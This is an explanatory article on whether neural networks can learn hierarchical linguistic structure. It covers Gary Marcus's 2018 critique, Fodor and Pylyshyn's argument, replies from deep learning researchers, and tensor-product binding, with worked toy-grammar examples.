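# Hierarchical structure in deep learning and Gary Marcus's argument that networks learn only flat correlations

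## What do "hierarchical", "generative" and "flat" mean?

In a hierarchical structure, parts form larger parts, which form still larger ones, as in a tree. Sentences are the usual example, because words group into phrases, phrases into clauses, and a clause can sit inside another clause. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers, and it produced the language models behind present-day chatbots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that deep learning has "no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure", because it learns correlations among features that are "flat". Researchers have disputed the claim ever since. Part of the dispute is about words, because people use "hierarchical" for at least three things and "generative" for two.

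### A grammar small enough to write out

Linguists call a group of words that behaves as a single unit a constituent. Where words can appear in a sentence shows how they are grouped. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "three parties from Brooklyn" can come before the verb "arrive", but "from" alone cannot. A description of English word order therefore has to refer to the whole phrase.

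A context-free grammar is a formal way to write such groupings down. It consists of a set of abstract symbols, a set of words, a list of rules, and a start symbol, usually S for "sentence". Each rule rewrites one abstract symbol as a sequence of symbols or words. The grammar is called "context-free" because a rule applies regardless of what surrounds the symbol. In the five-line example below, NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, N for noun and V for verb, and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

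```
S  → NP VP
NP → N | N that VP
VP → V | V NP
N  → cats | dogs
V  → chase | sleep
```

The grammar is crude. It allows "cats sleep dogs", for instance, because it does not separate verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. But it will do. To derive a sentence, start from S and keep rewriting until only words remain:

```
S
NP VP
N that VP VP
cats that VP VP
cats that V NP VP
cats that chase NP VP
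cats that chase N VP
cats that chase dogs VP
cats that chase dogs V
cats that chase dogs sleep
```

A line drawn from each symbol to whatever replaced it gives the sentence's parse tree. Brackets hold the same information in less space:

```
[S [NP [N cats] that [VP [V chase] [NP [N dogs]]]] [VP [V sleep]]]
```

In "cats that chase dogs sleep", "cats that chase dogs" is one noun phrase. The verb phrase "sleep" combines with that whole phrase, so it is the cats that sleep. "Dogs" is nested two levels deeper, as the object of "chase".

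A rule that ignores the tree could treat the nearest noun before a verb as its subject. This works for "cats sleep" and "dogs chase cats", but in "cats that chase dogs sleep" it gives "dogs" as the subject of "sleep" instead of "cats". English verbs often show which noun is the subject by agreeing with it in number. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), the verb is plural to match "keys", although the singular "cabinet" comes right before it.

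The rules for NP and VP mention each other, so a noun phrase can contain a verb phrase that contains another noun phrase. This is called recursion, where a rule applies inside its own output. Without the option "N that VP", the grammar yields 12 sentences, and the nearest-noun rule finds the right subject in all of them, so a learner who met only those sentences could not tell the two rules apart. With the option restored, but no that-clause allowed inside another, there are 420 sentences, and the nearest-noun rule picks the wrong noun as the subject of the main verb in 240 of them. (This count includes sentences like "cats that chase cats sleep", where the rule picks the second "cats" instead of the first.) One more level of nesting brings the total to 7,812. With no limit on nesting, the set is infinite, since any noun can take another that-clause.

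A system can get these sentences right without using a tree. One word-order rule handles the whole toy grammar: a verb directly after "that" takes the noun before "that" as its subject, and any other verb takes the first noun in the sentence. The rule fails only in fuller English, as in "dogs bark when cats that chase mice sleep", where the subject of "sleep" is neither the nearest noun nor the first. Jurafsky and Martin call two grammars weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings of words but give them different trees, and strongly equivalent if the trees match as well. A system can therefore produce all the right sentences without having the trees a linguist would draw, so correct output is weaker evidence about structure than it seems.

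### Flat representations

A representation is flat if it lists features side by side without recording which ones belong inside or attach to others. Marcus described it as a "simple, unstructured list, with every feature on equal footing". For the toy sentence, a flat representation might be the five words with their positions: cats 1, that 2, chase 3, dogs 4, sleep 5. This list preserves the whole sentence, so anyone who has the grammar can rebuild the tree from it. The representation is still flat because it doesn't record the tree itself.

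A grammar can allow more than one structure for the same sentence. Jurafsky and Martin use Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", which has two parse trees. In one, "in my pajamas" is part of the noun phrase with "elephant", and the elephant is wearing the pajamas. In the other, it attaches to the verb phrase, and the speaker is wearing them. The words and their positions are the same in both, so any representation of what the speaker meant must also record the attachment.

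### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is made of small computing units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs a single number. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel and pass their results to the next set. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep.

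Training means setting the weights. In gradient descent, a program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all those changes, and repeats with more examples.

Networks that process language are usually trained to predict the next word. The network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every word that might follow, and the word that actually follows is the correct answer. (Modern systems predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Nobody has to label the text or supply parse trees, so if a network trained this way develops something like a tree internally, it learned that structure from the text.

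Most of the evidence about hierarchy in language concerns two designs. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, its hidden state, as a memory of what came before. Jurafsky and Martin write the update as

h_t = g(U h_{t−1} + W x_t)

where x_t is the current word as a list of numbers, h_{t−1} is the previous state, U and W are tables of weights, and g is a fixed function applied to the sum. There is no set limit on how far back the memory can reach, but everything the network keeps about the earlier words must fit into that one state.

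A transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models, goes back to the earlier words directly by means of attention. For each word, attention computes a weighted sum over that word and the ones before it. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give before adding the complications, this is

a_i = Σ_{j≤i} α_ij x_j

where x_j represents word j, and the weight α_ij is larger the more similar word j is to word i. The weights add up to one. In a real transformer, training also shapes how the network measures similarity, and each layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel. After "The keys to the cabinet", a head can put most of its weight on "keys" and so make the plural available for predicting "are". Distance does not get in the way. Still, the words enter the sum as a sequence with positions, and the formula has no slot for a phrase.

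### Two senses of "generative"

In linguistics, "generative" describes a grammar. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined a generative grammar as an explicit system of rules that "assigns structural descriptions to sentences". A grammar generates a sentence if its rules give the sentence a structure. This is not a process that happens in time, and nobody need ever say the sentence. Chomsky was already complaining that readers took such a grammar for a model of how people speak or listen, when he meant it to describe what a speaker knows. He took the term "generative" from mathematical logic, which also gave linguists a way to state recursive rules precisely, and so to explain how a language can, in the phrase he borrowed from Wilhelm von Humboldt, "make infinite use of finite means".

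In statistics and machine learning, a generative model is a model of how data are produced, from which one can draw new examples. Sampling turns a next-word predictor into a generative model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest going to less likely words. A program picks a word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, gets new probabilities from the model, and repeats. "Generative AI" takes its name from this sense. A model of this kind needs no rules or trees, while the toy grammar above, which is generative in the linguist's sense, assigns no probabilities.

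The two senses meet in the probabilistic context-free grammar. As Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, explain, it is enough to attach a probability to each rule. Suppose a noun phrase in the toy grammar is a bare noun 70% of the time and takes a that-clause 30% of the time, a verb phrase has an object 40% of the time, and the two nouns are equally likely, as are the two verbs. The probability of "cats that chase dogs sleep" is then the product of the choices that lead to it:

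0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × (0.5)⁴ ≈ 0.003

About one in 320 sentences from the grammar will be this one. The grammar now produces sentences as well as assigning trees to them, so researchers often train networks on text from grammars like this to test whether they can discover hidden structure. The researchers know the tree behind each sentence, so they can check what the network has learned against it.

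A flat predictor, which predicts the next word from the last few words alone, has to learn each possible run of words separately, and the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. A model that has the hidden symbols can treat a whole stretch of words as one noun phrase and ignore the details. In an artificial grammar whose trees branch in two at each of four levels, a sentence has 16 words. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that five symbols predict the last word of such a sentence as well as all fifteen words before it do.

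### Three things called hierarchy

The hierarchy described so far is a tree of parts within one input, such as a sentence with a clause inside a noun phrase. Pictures have such trees too. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) gives the series nostril, nose, face, person. The tree differs from one sentence or picture to the next.

A network's stack of layers is also a hierarchy, since each layer builds on the output of the one below. But the stack is part of the network, not the sentence, so it has the same number of layers for "cats sleep" as for a page of legal prose. In the toy grammar, by contrast, each further that-clause nested inside the last makes the tree two levels deeper. Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, saw this mismatch as a real difficulty. A computer program can allocate new memory for each node of a tree and link the pieces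 together. Hinton pointed out that a neural network cannot assign neurons to nodes on the fly, because what a neuron does depends on weights that change only slowly. His paper proposes a way around the problem but does not describe a working system.

Layers can correspond to tree levels if researchers design the data and the network that way. Cagnetta and colleagues used artificial sentences whose trees, unlike those of ordinary sentences, all had the same shape. They built one of their networks with one layer for each level of the tree.

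Concepts also form taxonomies, in which a corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal. Each concept is a kind of the one above it, rather than a part of it as a nose is part of a face. A taxonomy also stays the same whatever sentence or picture one is looking at. Next-word prediction gives a model plenty of evidence about taxonomies. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" can learn that all three are kinds of flower.

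Much of the argument over whether deep learning handles hierarchy comes from confusing these meanings. The fact that lower layers of an image network respond to edges and higher ones to whole objects doesn't show that the network records which nose goes with which face in a crowded photograph. Marcus did not dispute that description of the layers. He mentions internal units that respond to horizontal lines or to more complex elements of a picture, and notes that "deep" refers to the number of hidden layers, not to any depth of concept. Similarly, a language model that sorts corgis under dogs and dogs under animals may still be unable to find the subject of "sleep" in "cats that chase dogs sleep". Critics make the reverse error when they take a network's mistakes on nested clauses as proof that its layers build nothing complex.

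## What did Marcus argue, and how did deep learning researchers reply?

In his January 2018 paper, Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. The third, which he discusses in about a page, concerns hierarchical structure. Its heading, like eight of the others, contains the words "thus far", which restrict the claim to the systems of the time.

### The argument of 2018

The page follows a discussion of Robin Jia and Percy Liang's tests of networks that answer questions by highlighting words in a paragraph. Given a paragraph on the Super Bowl, one network correctly picked out the quarterback John Elway. Jia and Liang then added misleading sentences to the paragraphs, such as one about an invented quarterback in an invented game. Mean accuracy across sixteen networks fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus thought a linguist like Chomsky would find this unsurprising.

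Marcus wrote that most language models of the day represent a sentence as a mere sequence of words, whereas language builds larger structures recursively out of smaller ones. In his example, "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the main clause is "the teenager set a record", and the embedded clause specifies which teenager. He attributed the problem to flat features. Trees that separate main clauses from embedded ones are "not inherently or directly represented" in such systems, which must instead use stand-ins, such as a word's position in the sequence, that he considered "ultimately inadequate". For instance, a system that takes the nearest noun as the subject will wrongly identify "the Atlantic" as the subject of "set a record".

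Marcus had conjectured in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that recurrent networks would have trouble extending recursive structure to unfamiliar sentences. As evidence, he cited recent tests by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017), in which recurrent networks given made-up commands failed when they had to combine known parts in new ways. He expected similar trouble in planning and motor control.

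Marcus's step from "not directly represented" to "forced to use stand-ins" is weak. People also hear a sentence one word at a time, and nobody concludes from this that they don't represent its tree structure. Marcus grants earlier in the paper that networks develop their own intermediate representations and that, with unlimited data, they could represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs. His claim therefore has to be about what networks learn from limited data, and his only evidence for that was their errors, which don't establish the cause. A network that looked for words in the paragraph resembling those in the question would also be misled by Jia and Liang's extra sentences, whether or not it represented sentences as trees.

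Marcus's wording is more careful than the heading suggests. He writes of "most current" language models and says the core problem holds "at least at present". He mainly discusses recurrent networks and does not mention the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in June 2017. He also does not use the word "generative" in the discussion, though it appears in the statistical sense in a footnote elsewhere in the paper. Chomsky's sense of the word reached the debate about neural networks through two of his allies.

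### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument of 1988

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized an earlier generation of networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple linked units. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with what they called the Classical view, that thinking operates on structures of symbols, as a computer program does. Both sides accepted that inner states stand for things in the world, but they disagreed about how those states relate to each other. In a connectionist network, one node can only raise or lower the activity of another, whereas in a Classical system one representation can also be part of another.

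Their simplest example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever something of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. "A" is part of the expression "A and B", and the rule works for any P and Q, however long. In the network version, a node labeled "A and B" excites a node labeled "A". The labels are there for human readers. The "A and B" node has no parts, and inferring "C" from "C and D" requires a separate link.

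A flat list of features can become ambiguous when a sentence has two clauses. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on six features: John as agent (the one who does something), loves, Mary as patient (the one it happens to), Bill as agent, hates, and Sally as patient. The same six features also represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary." The list records everyone's role but not whether Mary is loved or hated. This is a failure of binding, the recording of which element fills which role.

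One could add finer features, such as "agent of loving Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as the universe has had seconds. Even those features could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". The remaining option is to give the features an internal structure of parts, which is what the Classical view already proposes.

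Fodor and Pylyshyn also adopted Chomsky's argument that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences only because their knowledge of language is "generative", and they extended it to thought. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had objected that people are bad at recursion, as anyone who tries to understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" will notice. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, since people have no difficulty with "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which is also recursive. Both points matter for tests of present-day networks, because people also struggle with three clauses nested as in the first example.

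Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged a large exception to their argument. A network can implement a Classical machine, since one can wire up units to do anything a computer does. They denied that a network could have structured symbols and still offer an alternative to the Classical view. They also wrote that there did not seem to be any other way to get the effect of structured symbols in a network, or that if there was, nobody had shown how. This second point was a challenge to connectionists rather than a proof.

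### The copying experiment

Marcus tested the general complaint in a 1997 experiment, published in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). (Eliminative connectionism holds that networks make symbols and rules unnecessary for explaining the mind.) He trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, using one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with ten hidden units between them. The network learned to copy all 1,024 possible patterns when trained on all of them. The last digit of a binary number is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even, and a network trained only on even numbers failed on every odd one because it always set the last digit to 0. Given 1111111111 (1,023), it produced 1111111110 (1,022). His 2018 paper gives the result as f(15) = 14. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

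The cause lies in back-propagation, the standard way to calculate the weight changes for gradient descent. For the weight from a unit a to an output unit j, the change after each example is

Δw = η (t_j − o_j) o_j (1 − o_j) x_a

where η is a constant that sets the speed of learning, t_j is the correct output, o_j is the network's actual output and x_a is the activity of unit a. If an input unit is off in every training example, x_a is always zero and its outgoing weights never change. The formula for one output unit also contains nothing about the other output units. Nine digits can therefore learn to copy without teaching the tenth anything. All that the tenth output unit gets from training is that the right answer is 0.

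Always answering 0 fits the training data, where every number ended in 0, and Marcus did not call it a mathematical mistake. He argued that people generalize differently. In what he describes as informal testing, adults shown such examples copied the final 1. He had firmer evidence from infants. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to sequences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then heard sequences made entirely of new syllables. They paid attention for longer to "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which keeps it.

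Copying a number involves no tree structure, but the experiment bears on hierarchy because grammatical rules are about variables. The rule S → NP VP holds for any noun phrase, including one with a word the learner has never met. Marcus therefore ran a second experiment with words. He trained a simple recurrent network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When he then gave it "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket". The network had one unit for each word, and the unit for "blicket" had not been trained.

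The scope of this failure depends on how a network encodes its input. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) considers a network with a single input unit, whose activity is the number itself, and a single link to the output. With a weight of 1 on the link, the network copies any number, though it cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers. Marcus concluded that the simple claim that networks "cannot represent rules" is wrong. The failure occurs in networks that spread one variable over many units and train each unit's weights separately.

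Marcus found that a network needs practice with a unit in the same task it is tested on. He gave a network four-digit binary numbers with an extra input that told it either to copy the number or to flip every digit. He trained it to flip all sixteen numbers but to copy only the even ones. It still could not copy 1111, even though it had met the final 1 many times while flipping. Present-day language models break a made-up word such as "blicket" into familiar pieces, nearly all of which appear somewhere in a large body of text. The word is no longer outside their training in the way it was in 1997, so the old result cannot establish what they do.

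Marcus was also unconvinced by an apparent counterexample from Jeffrey Elman, who had trained his simple recurrent network on sentences with embedded clauses. The network often predicted sensible continuations for strings such as "boys who chase dogs". Marcus pointed out that to make a verb agree with its subject, the network only has to track whether the subject is singular or plural. If "cats" and "dogs" produce the same hidden activity, it can get every verb right and have no record of which animal the sentence was about. Correct agreement is therefore evidence that a network has found the right position in the sentence, but not that it has bound a particular noun to a role.

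### Four separate claims

Marcus's 2018 paper conflates four independent claims. The most basic is that networks' representations are flat, meaning that they don't record which parts belong inside which. A probe, a small model trained to read a property out of a network's internal activity, can look for this nesting, but it may find information that the network never uses. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already set a stricter standard: for a system to count as Classical, the structure of its symbols must cause its behaviour. Researchers can test for this by altering the activity that encodes where a phrase attaches in a sentence's parse tree. If the output changes as the tree predicts, the representation isn't flat.

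Marcus also argued that networks will not learn hierarchical structure from training. The 1998 paper is the better source for this claim, because in it he says that his argument is "about learning, not representation". A counterexample would therefore have to be a network that learned from word sequences alone, without trees built in by its designers, and then followed a hierarchical rule even though a word-order rule fitted its training data equally well.

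He inferred from these that networks fail on unfamiliar combinations. Reliable success on combinations missing from the training data would refute this, but it is hard to be sure what was missing when a network was trained on much of the web. Neither success nor failure would establish whether the network has trees. It might succeed by using substitutes that are good enough, and people's trouble with stacked clauses shows that failure doesn't rule trees out.

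The last claim is that engineers must add symbolic machinery. Marcus proposed hybrids in which deep learning handles perception and symbolic programs handle inference and abstraction. A symbolic rule such as f = ma, for example, works even for masses nobody has measured before. An ordinary network that did just as well without the addition would count against him. The implications are less clear if researchers found symbols inside an ordinary trained network. Marcus had argued in 1998 that anyone who wants to do without symbols must show that their network is not a "covert implementation" of a symbolic system, for instance by showing that its intermediate states do not match that system's. By this test, a network that learned trees and variables on its own would support his view that thinking needs symbols, but refute his view that engineers have to put them in.

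### The replies of 2018

Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) collected the first replies, which appeared on Twitter within 72 hours. Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of the machine-learning conference NIPS, wrote ten posts. In the first, which the technology site TNW reprinted, he called the article disappointing and complained that Marcus barely addressed achievements such as translation. He mainly objected to Marcus's premise, writing that "DL learns representations as well as mappings." He wrote that a translation network reads the source sentence, represents it in memory and then generates the output, and that it works better than anything symbolic AI ever produced. He described deep learning as a new style of programming that was still working out its reusable components, such as convolution and memory units.

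Dietterich's reply was a good answer to the idea that networks only associate inputs with outputs, but it did not address hierarchy. A network's stored representation of a sentence may not record which words and phrases attach to which. Good translation is indirect evidence that it does, since a wrong attachment often gives a wrong translation, but Dietterich did not make that argument. His list of components was also compatible with Marcus's position, because Marcus had named networks with a separate memory as a tentative step towards the hybrids he wanted.

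Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". According to Synced, he suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. The charge was unfair, because Marcus's paper discusses learning without labels and says that it is compatible with deep learning. But LeCun had found a weak point in Marcus's view of unsupervised learning. Marcus had written that he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference", but next-word prediction, which needs no labels, later produced the language models that now hold conversations and write software.

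Marcus answered his critics that month in an essay, *In Defense of Skepticism about Deep Learning*, which distinguished two abilities involving hierarchy. He called deep learning the best technique ever for hierarchical feature detection, which builds lines out of pixels, letters out of lines and words out of letters. But he thought it did badly at referring explicitly to the parts of a larger whole, as a grammar refers to a noun phrase. This distinction narrows his 2018 claim to the kind of hierarchy that a parse tree has.

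The dispute resumed late in the year, after Marcus shared an interview in which Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, said the field had to extend its methods to reasoning and causality. Marcus gave his side in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). Dietterich had pointed out that nobody had proved any formal limits on deep learning. Marcus conceded this but said there was strong suggestive evidence of limits, such as poor language comprehension. He also criticised the rival programme of LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who had written in *Nature* in 2015 that AI needed new paradigms to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers). Hinton had compared belief in symbols to the old belief that light needs an aether to travel through.

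Marcus thought Hinton's own proposal undermined his comparison of symbols to aether. As he understood the talk, Hinton was suggesting a way to map hierarchical sets of symbols onto vectors. If a network did that, Marcus wrote, its symbols would be real causes of its behaviour, unlike aether, which does not exist. By this point the two sides nearly agreed about what a successful network might contain, and much of their remaining disagreement was about whether to call it symbolic. Whether training alone could produce such a network still had to be tested by experiment.

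### From syntax to meaning

Marcus made the same complaint in terms of compositionality in *Rebooting AI* (2019), a book for general readers that he wrote with computer scientist Ernest Davis. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Marcus and Davis argued that deep learning has no direct way to handle compositionality because it collects many unstructured correlations.

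Three years later, in *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know* (2022), Marcus and the linguist Elliot Murphy argued that language models lack compositionality, reference (the connection between words and the world), and a cognitive model (a lasting picture of a situation that each new sentence updates). They wrote that the brain works on representations "organized into structures (not lists)". One of their examples was the image generator DALL-E, which, when asked for a blue cube on top of a red one, was as likely as not to put the red cube on top. Their claim that language models do not connect to software that acts in the world is now out of date, since AI agents do this routinely.

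Marcus and Murphy also conceded that models like GPT-3 "produce well-formed prose", but wrote that they give no interpretable representation of how the parts of a sentence relate. In 2018 Marcus had argued that the networks' stand-ins for syntax were inadequate, which should have kept them from producing well-formed prose, at least in long and nested sentences. The emphasis had now moved to meaning and to whether anyone can inspect what a model represents. Marcus and Murphy acknowledged in a footnote that such inspection is difficult with GPT-3. DALL-E's pictures show how it has interpreted a sentence, while GPT-3 outputs only more words, so any measure of its understanding is indirect.

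The shift makes the argument harder to test and less specific to deep learning. A program that only predicts words is given no meanings, so one can say that it lacks composed meanings whether it is a neural network or a hand-written probabilistic grammar. Syntax is a fairer test, because one can tell from the words whether a system has matched the verb with the right noun. Marcus was still testing nested structure in 2025, on OpenAI's o3-mini, and in 2026 he was still arguing for built-in symbols, this time in discussing GPT-6 Astra.

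## Does learning from correlations rule out hierarchical structure in principle?

Some linguists hold a stricter view than Marcus does. They think a system that learns statistics from word sequences cannot have a grammar at all, however well it writes. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) describe language models as probabilistic models that analyse "flattened" strings of words, meaning sentences without their tree structure. They trace such models back to 1913, when the mathematician Andrei Markov studied how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They argue that the human mind uses a recursive function to form hierarchical structures of thought, and that those structures determine meaning. A language model may quack like a duck, they write, but "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one". If they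 are right, no amount of training data could give such a model a grammar, and no test result could show that it has one.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument holds that language is a system that generates sentences from structural representations, that language models, like Markov's, are statistical models trained on strings, and that linguists have accepted since Chomsky's 1957 work that string statistics cannot characterize such a system. It concludes that language models do not model language. Chomsky's evidence was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that a simple Markov model cannot tell from nonsense because the model relies on how often words occur together.

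Futrell and Mahowald object to the last step. A system that learns from strings is not limited to representing strings, just as children who learn from speech are not limited to representing patterns of sound.

### Statistics that depend on a tree

A Markov model predicts each word from a fixed number of words before it. A probabilistic grammar also predicts the next word, but its predictions depend on the tree. Take the toy grammar of cats and dogs, in which a noun phrase has a that-clause 30% of the time. Its predictions after two similar openings are:

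```
                        a verb    "that"    end of sentence
cats chase dogs           0         0.3          0.7
cats that chase dogs      0.7       0.3          0
```

Both openings end in "chase dogs", so a Markov model that predicts from the last two words has to make the same prediction for both, even though the cats in the longer opening still lack a main verb. A model with a wider window has the same problem with longer sentences. "Cats chase dogs that chase dogs" is a complete sentence, but "cats that chase dogs that chase dogs" is not, though their last five words are the same. Adding another "that chase dogs" to both moves the difference three words further back.

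A model can therefore be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Futrell and Mahowald give probabilistic context-free grammars as an example, and add that one can attach probabilities even to Minimalist grammars, a formal version of Chomsky's later theory of syntax. They also cite a large literature on grammar induction, in which programs recover hidden grammatical structure from strings alone.

A defender of Bolhuis and colleagues could answer that the toy grammar has trees only because someone wrote its rules before attaching probabilities, whereas a neural network starts with weights and no rules. The objection is fair, and Futrell and Mahowald accept that whether a particular network has acquired such a system is an empirical question. But that question is worth investigating only if numbers can represent a tree and a network of feasible size can use one.

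Marcus never claimed that learning from correlations rules out hierarchical structure in principle. He granted that networks could represent any finite mapping given unlimited data, and wrote that with infinite computing resources as well, there might be little need for any other technique. This concession does little to weaken his argument. English sentences of up to twenty words form a finite set, so a big enough network could store a tree for each one, but there are far too many for any real network to do so. A useful representation has to build the trees of new sentences from parts it already has.

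### How a list of numbers can record who chases whom

Real networks represent words as vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a network represents "cats" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors. Then "cats chase dogs" gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). Adding the vector for "chase" changes both sums by the same amount, so the two sentences still have identical vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn's list of six features failed for a similar reason.

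The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain it with the same pair of sentences. Each element of a structure, or filler, has a vector, and each position it can occupy, or role, has a vector too. To bind a filler to a role, one takes their tensor product, which is a table containing every number of the one multiplied by every number of the other. One then adds up the tables for all the pairs:

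M = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

where f_i is a filler and r_i is its role. Let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The product of cats and subject is a table with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the product of dogs and object has its 1 in the bottom right corner. Again leaving out the verb, the sums are:

```
cats chase dogs               dogs chase cats

        subject  object               subject  object
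cats       1       0          cats       0       1
dogs       0       1          dogs       1       0
```

The two sentences now have different representations. Multiplying the table by the vector for the subject role, row by row, gives the vector for the word in that role. For "cats chase dogs", the upper row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the lower row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. For "dogs chase cats", the same calculation gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

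Reading out a filler like this is called unbinding. The role vectors do not have to be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the object's vector were (1, 1) instead, the table for "cats chase dogs" would have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the subject's vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. But multiplying it by (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject's vector and 0 with the object's, recovers (1, 0), the vector for cats, exactly. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow at most two independent roles, so a third would cause some interference, though McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be highly accurate.

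A network does not have to keep its table in this readable form. It can join the rows into a single list, then stretch, rotate and shift it. The numbers will look meaningless, but they still encode the structure, and a later layer can undo the changes with one more multiplication. Whether Marcus is right to call the features flat depends on whether the rest of the network can recover which filler occupies which role. Inspecting the format cannot settle this, because every vector looks like "a simple, unstructured list."

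A network could instead have a separate feature for every pairing of word and role, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, it would need a million features, plus 20 more for each new word to appear in every role. With binding, it needs only 50,000 word vectors and 20 role vectors, and a new word such as "blicket" needs just one vector to fill any role. This is close to what Marcus wanted from a variable, an operation that works whatever value the variable takes. Smolensky meant tensor products as a way to design networks, but McCoy and colleagues report that the vectors inside several ordinary trained language models come close to being tensor products.

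### What nesting costs

In "cats that chase dogs sleep", the dogs are the object within a clause within the subject. Smolensky's method handles this by binding repeatedly, so that one term of the sum is

dogs ⊗ object ⊗ clause ⊗ subject

Unbinding the subject role, then the clause role, then the object role recovers the dogs. A few roles are enough to represent any tree in which each phrase has two parts. *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (2011) uses three, for a phrase's label, its left part and its right part.

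The problem is size, because each binding multiplies the length of the representation by the length of the role vector. With 300 numbers for a word and three for a role, one level of nesting takes 900 numbers, two levels take 2,700 and five take 72,900. Symbols at different depths have tables of different sizes, which must be kept side by side, so the total for five levels is 109,200. Marcus's estimate in *The Algebraic Mind* was much higher, at about ten million units for a five-level structure, according to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026). That is roughly 25 to the fifth power, so his figure differs from the smaller one mainly in how many numbers each level gets.

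Other methods keep the size constant. Circular convolution, for example, mixes a filler and a role into a vector no longer than either, but unbinding returns the filler plus noise, which accumulates as the structure grows. *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) describes the usual remedy, a clean-up step, often done by a separate network, that turns the noisy result back into a known vector. Longer vectors can also help. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tests several binding methods as descriptions of recurrent networks trained to process digit sequences. Multiplying filler and role entry by entry failed with vectors of 20 numbers, but with 60 it worked about as well as the tensor product.

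Chuma and colleagues, who propose their own binding method, reject approximate binding as worthless. In their view, if a representation cannot be taken apart exactly, its parts were mixed rather than composed. They also argue that a network with no built-in operation on variables does not acquire one by being made larger. But human memory for sentences is not exact either, and people lose track after two or three nested clauses. A code that becomes unreliable with depth would fit human behaviour better than one that never does. A transformer also does not need to compress a sentence into one vector, because it keeps a vector for each word and can store in each what that word attaches to.

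### Brackets, and what a fixed number of layers can do

A network also has to be able to compute the structure. Theorists usually study this with strings of brackets. In "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", each noun opens a dependency and the verbs close them in reverse order, so the sentence has the pattern ((())). Different kinds of bracket stand for different kinds of dependency, and an opening bracket must have a closing one of its own kind. The simplification is reasonable because Chomsky and the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be obtained from bracket strings by filtering them with a finite-state pattern and relabelling the symbols.

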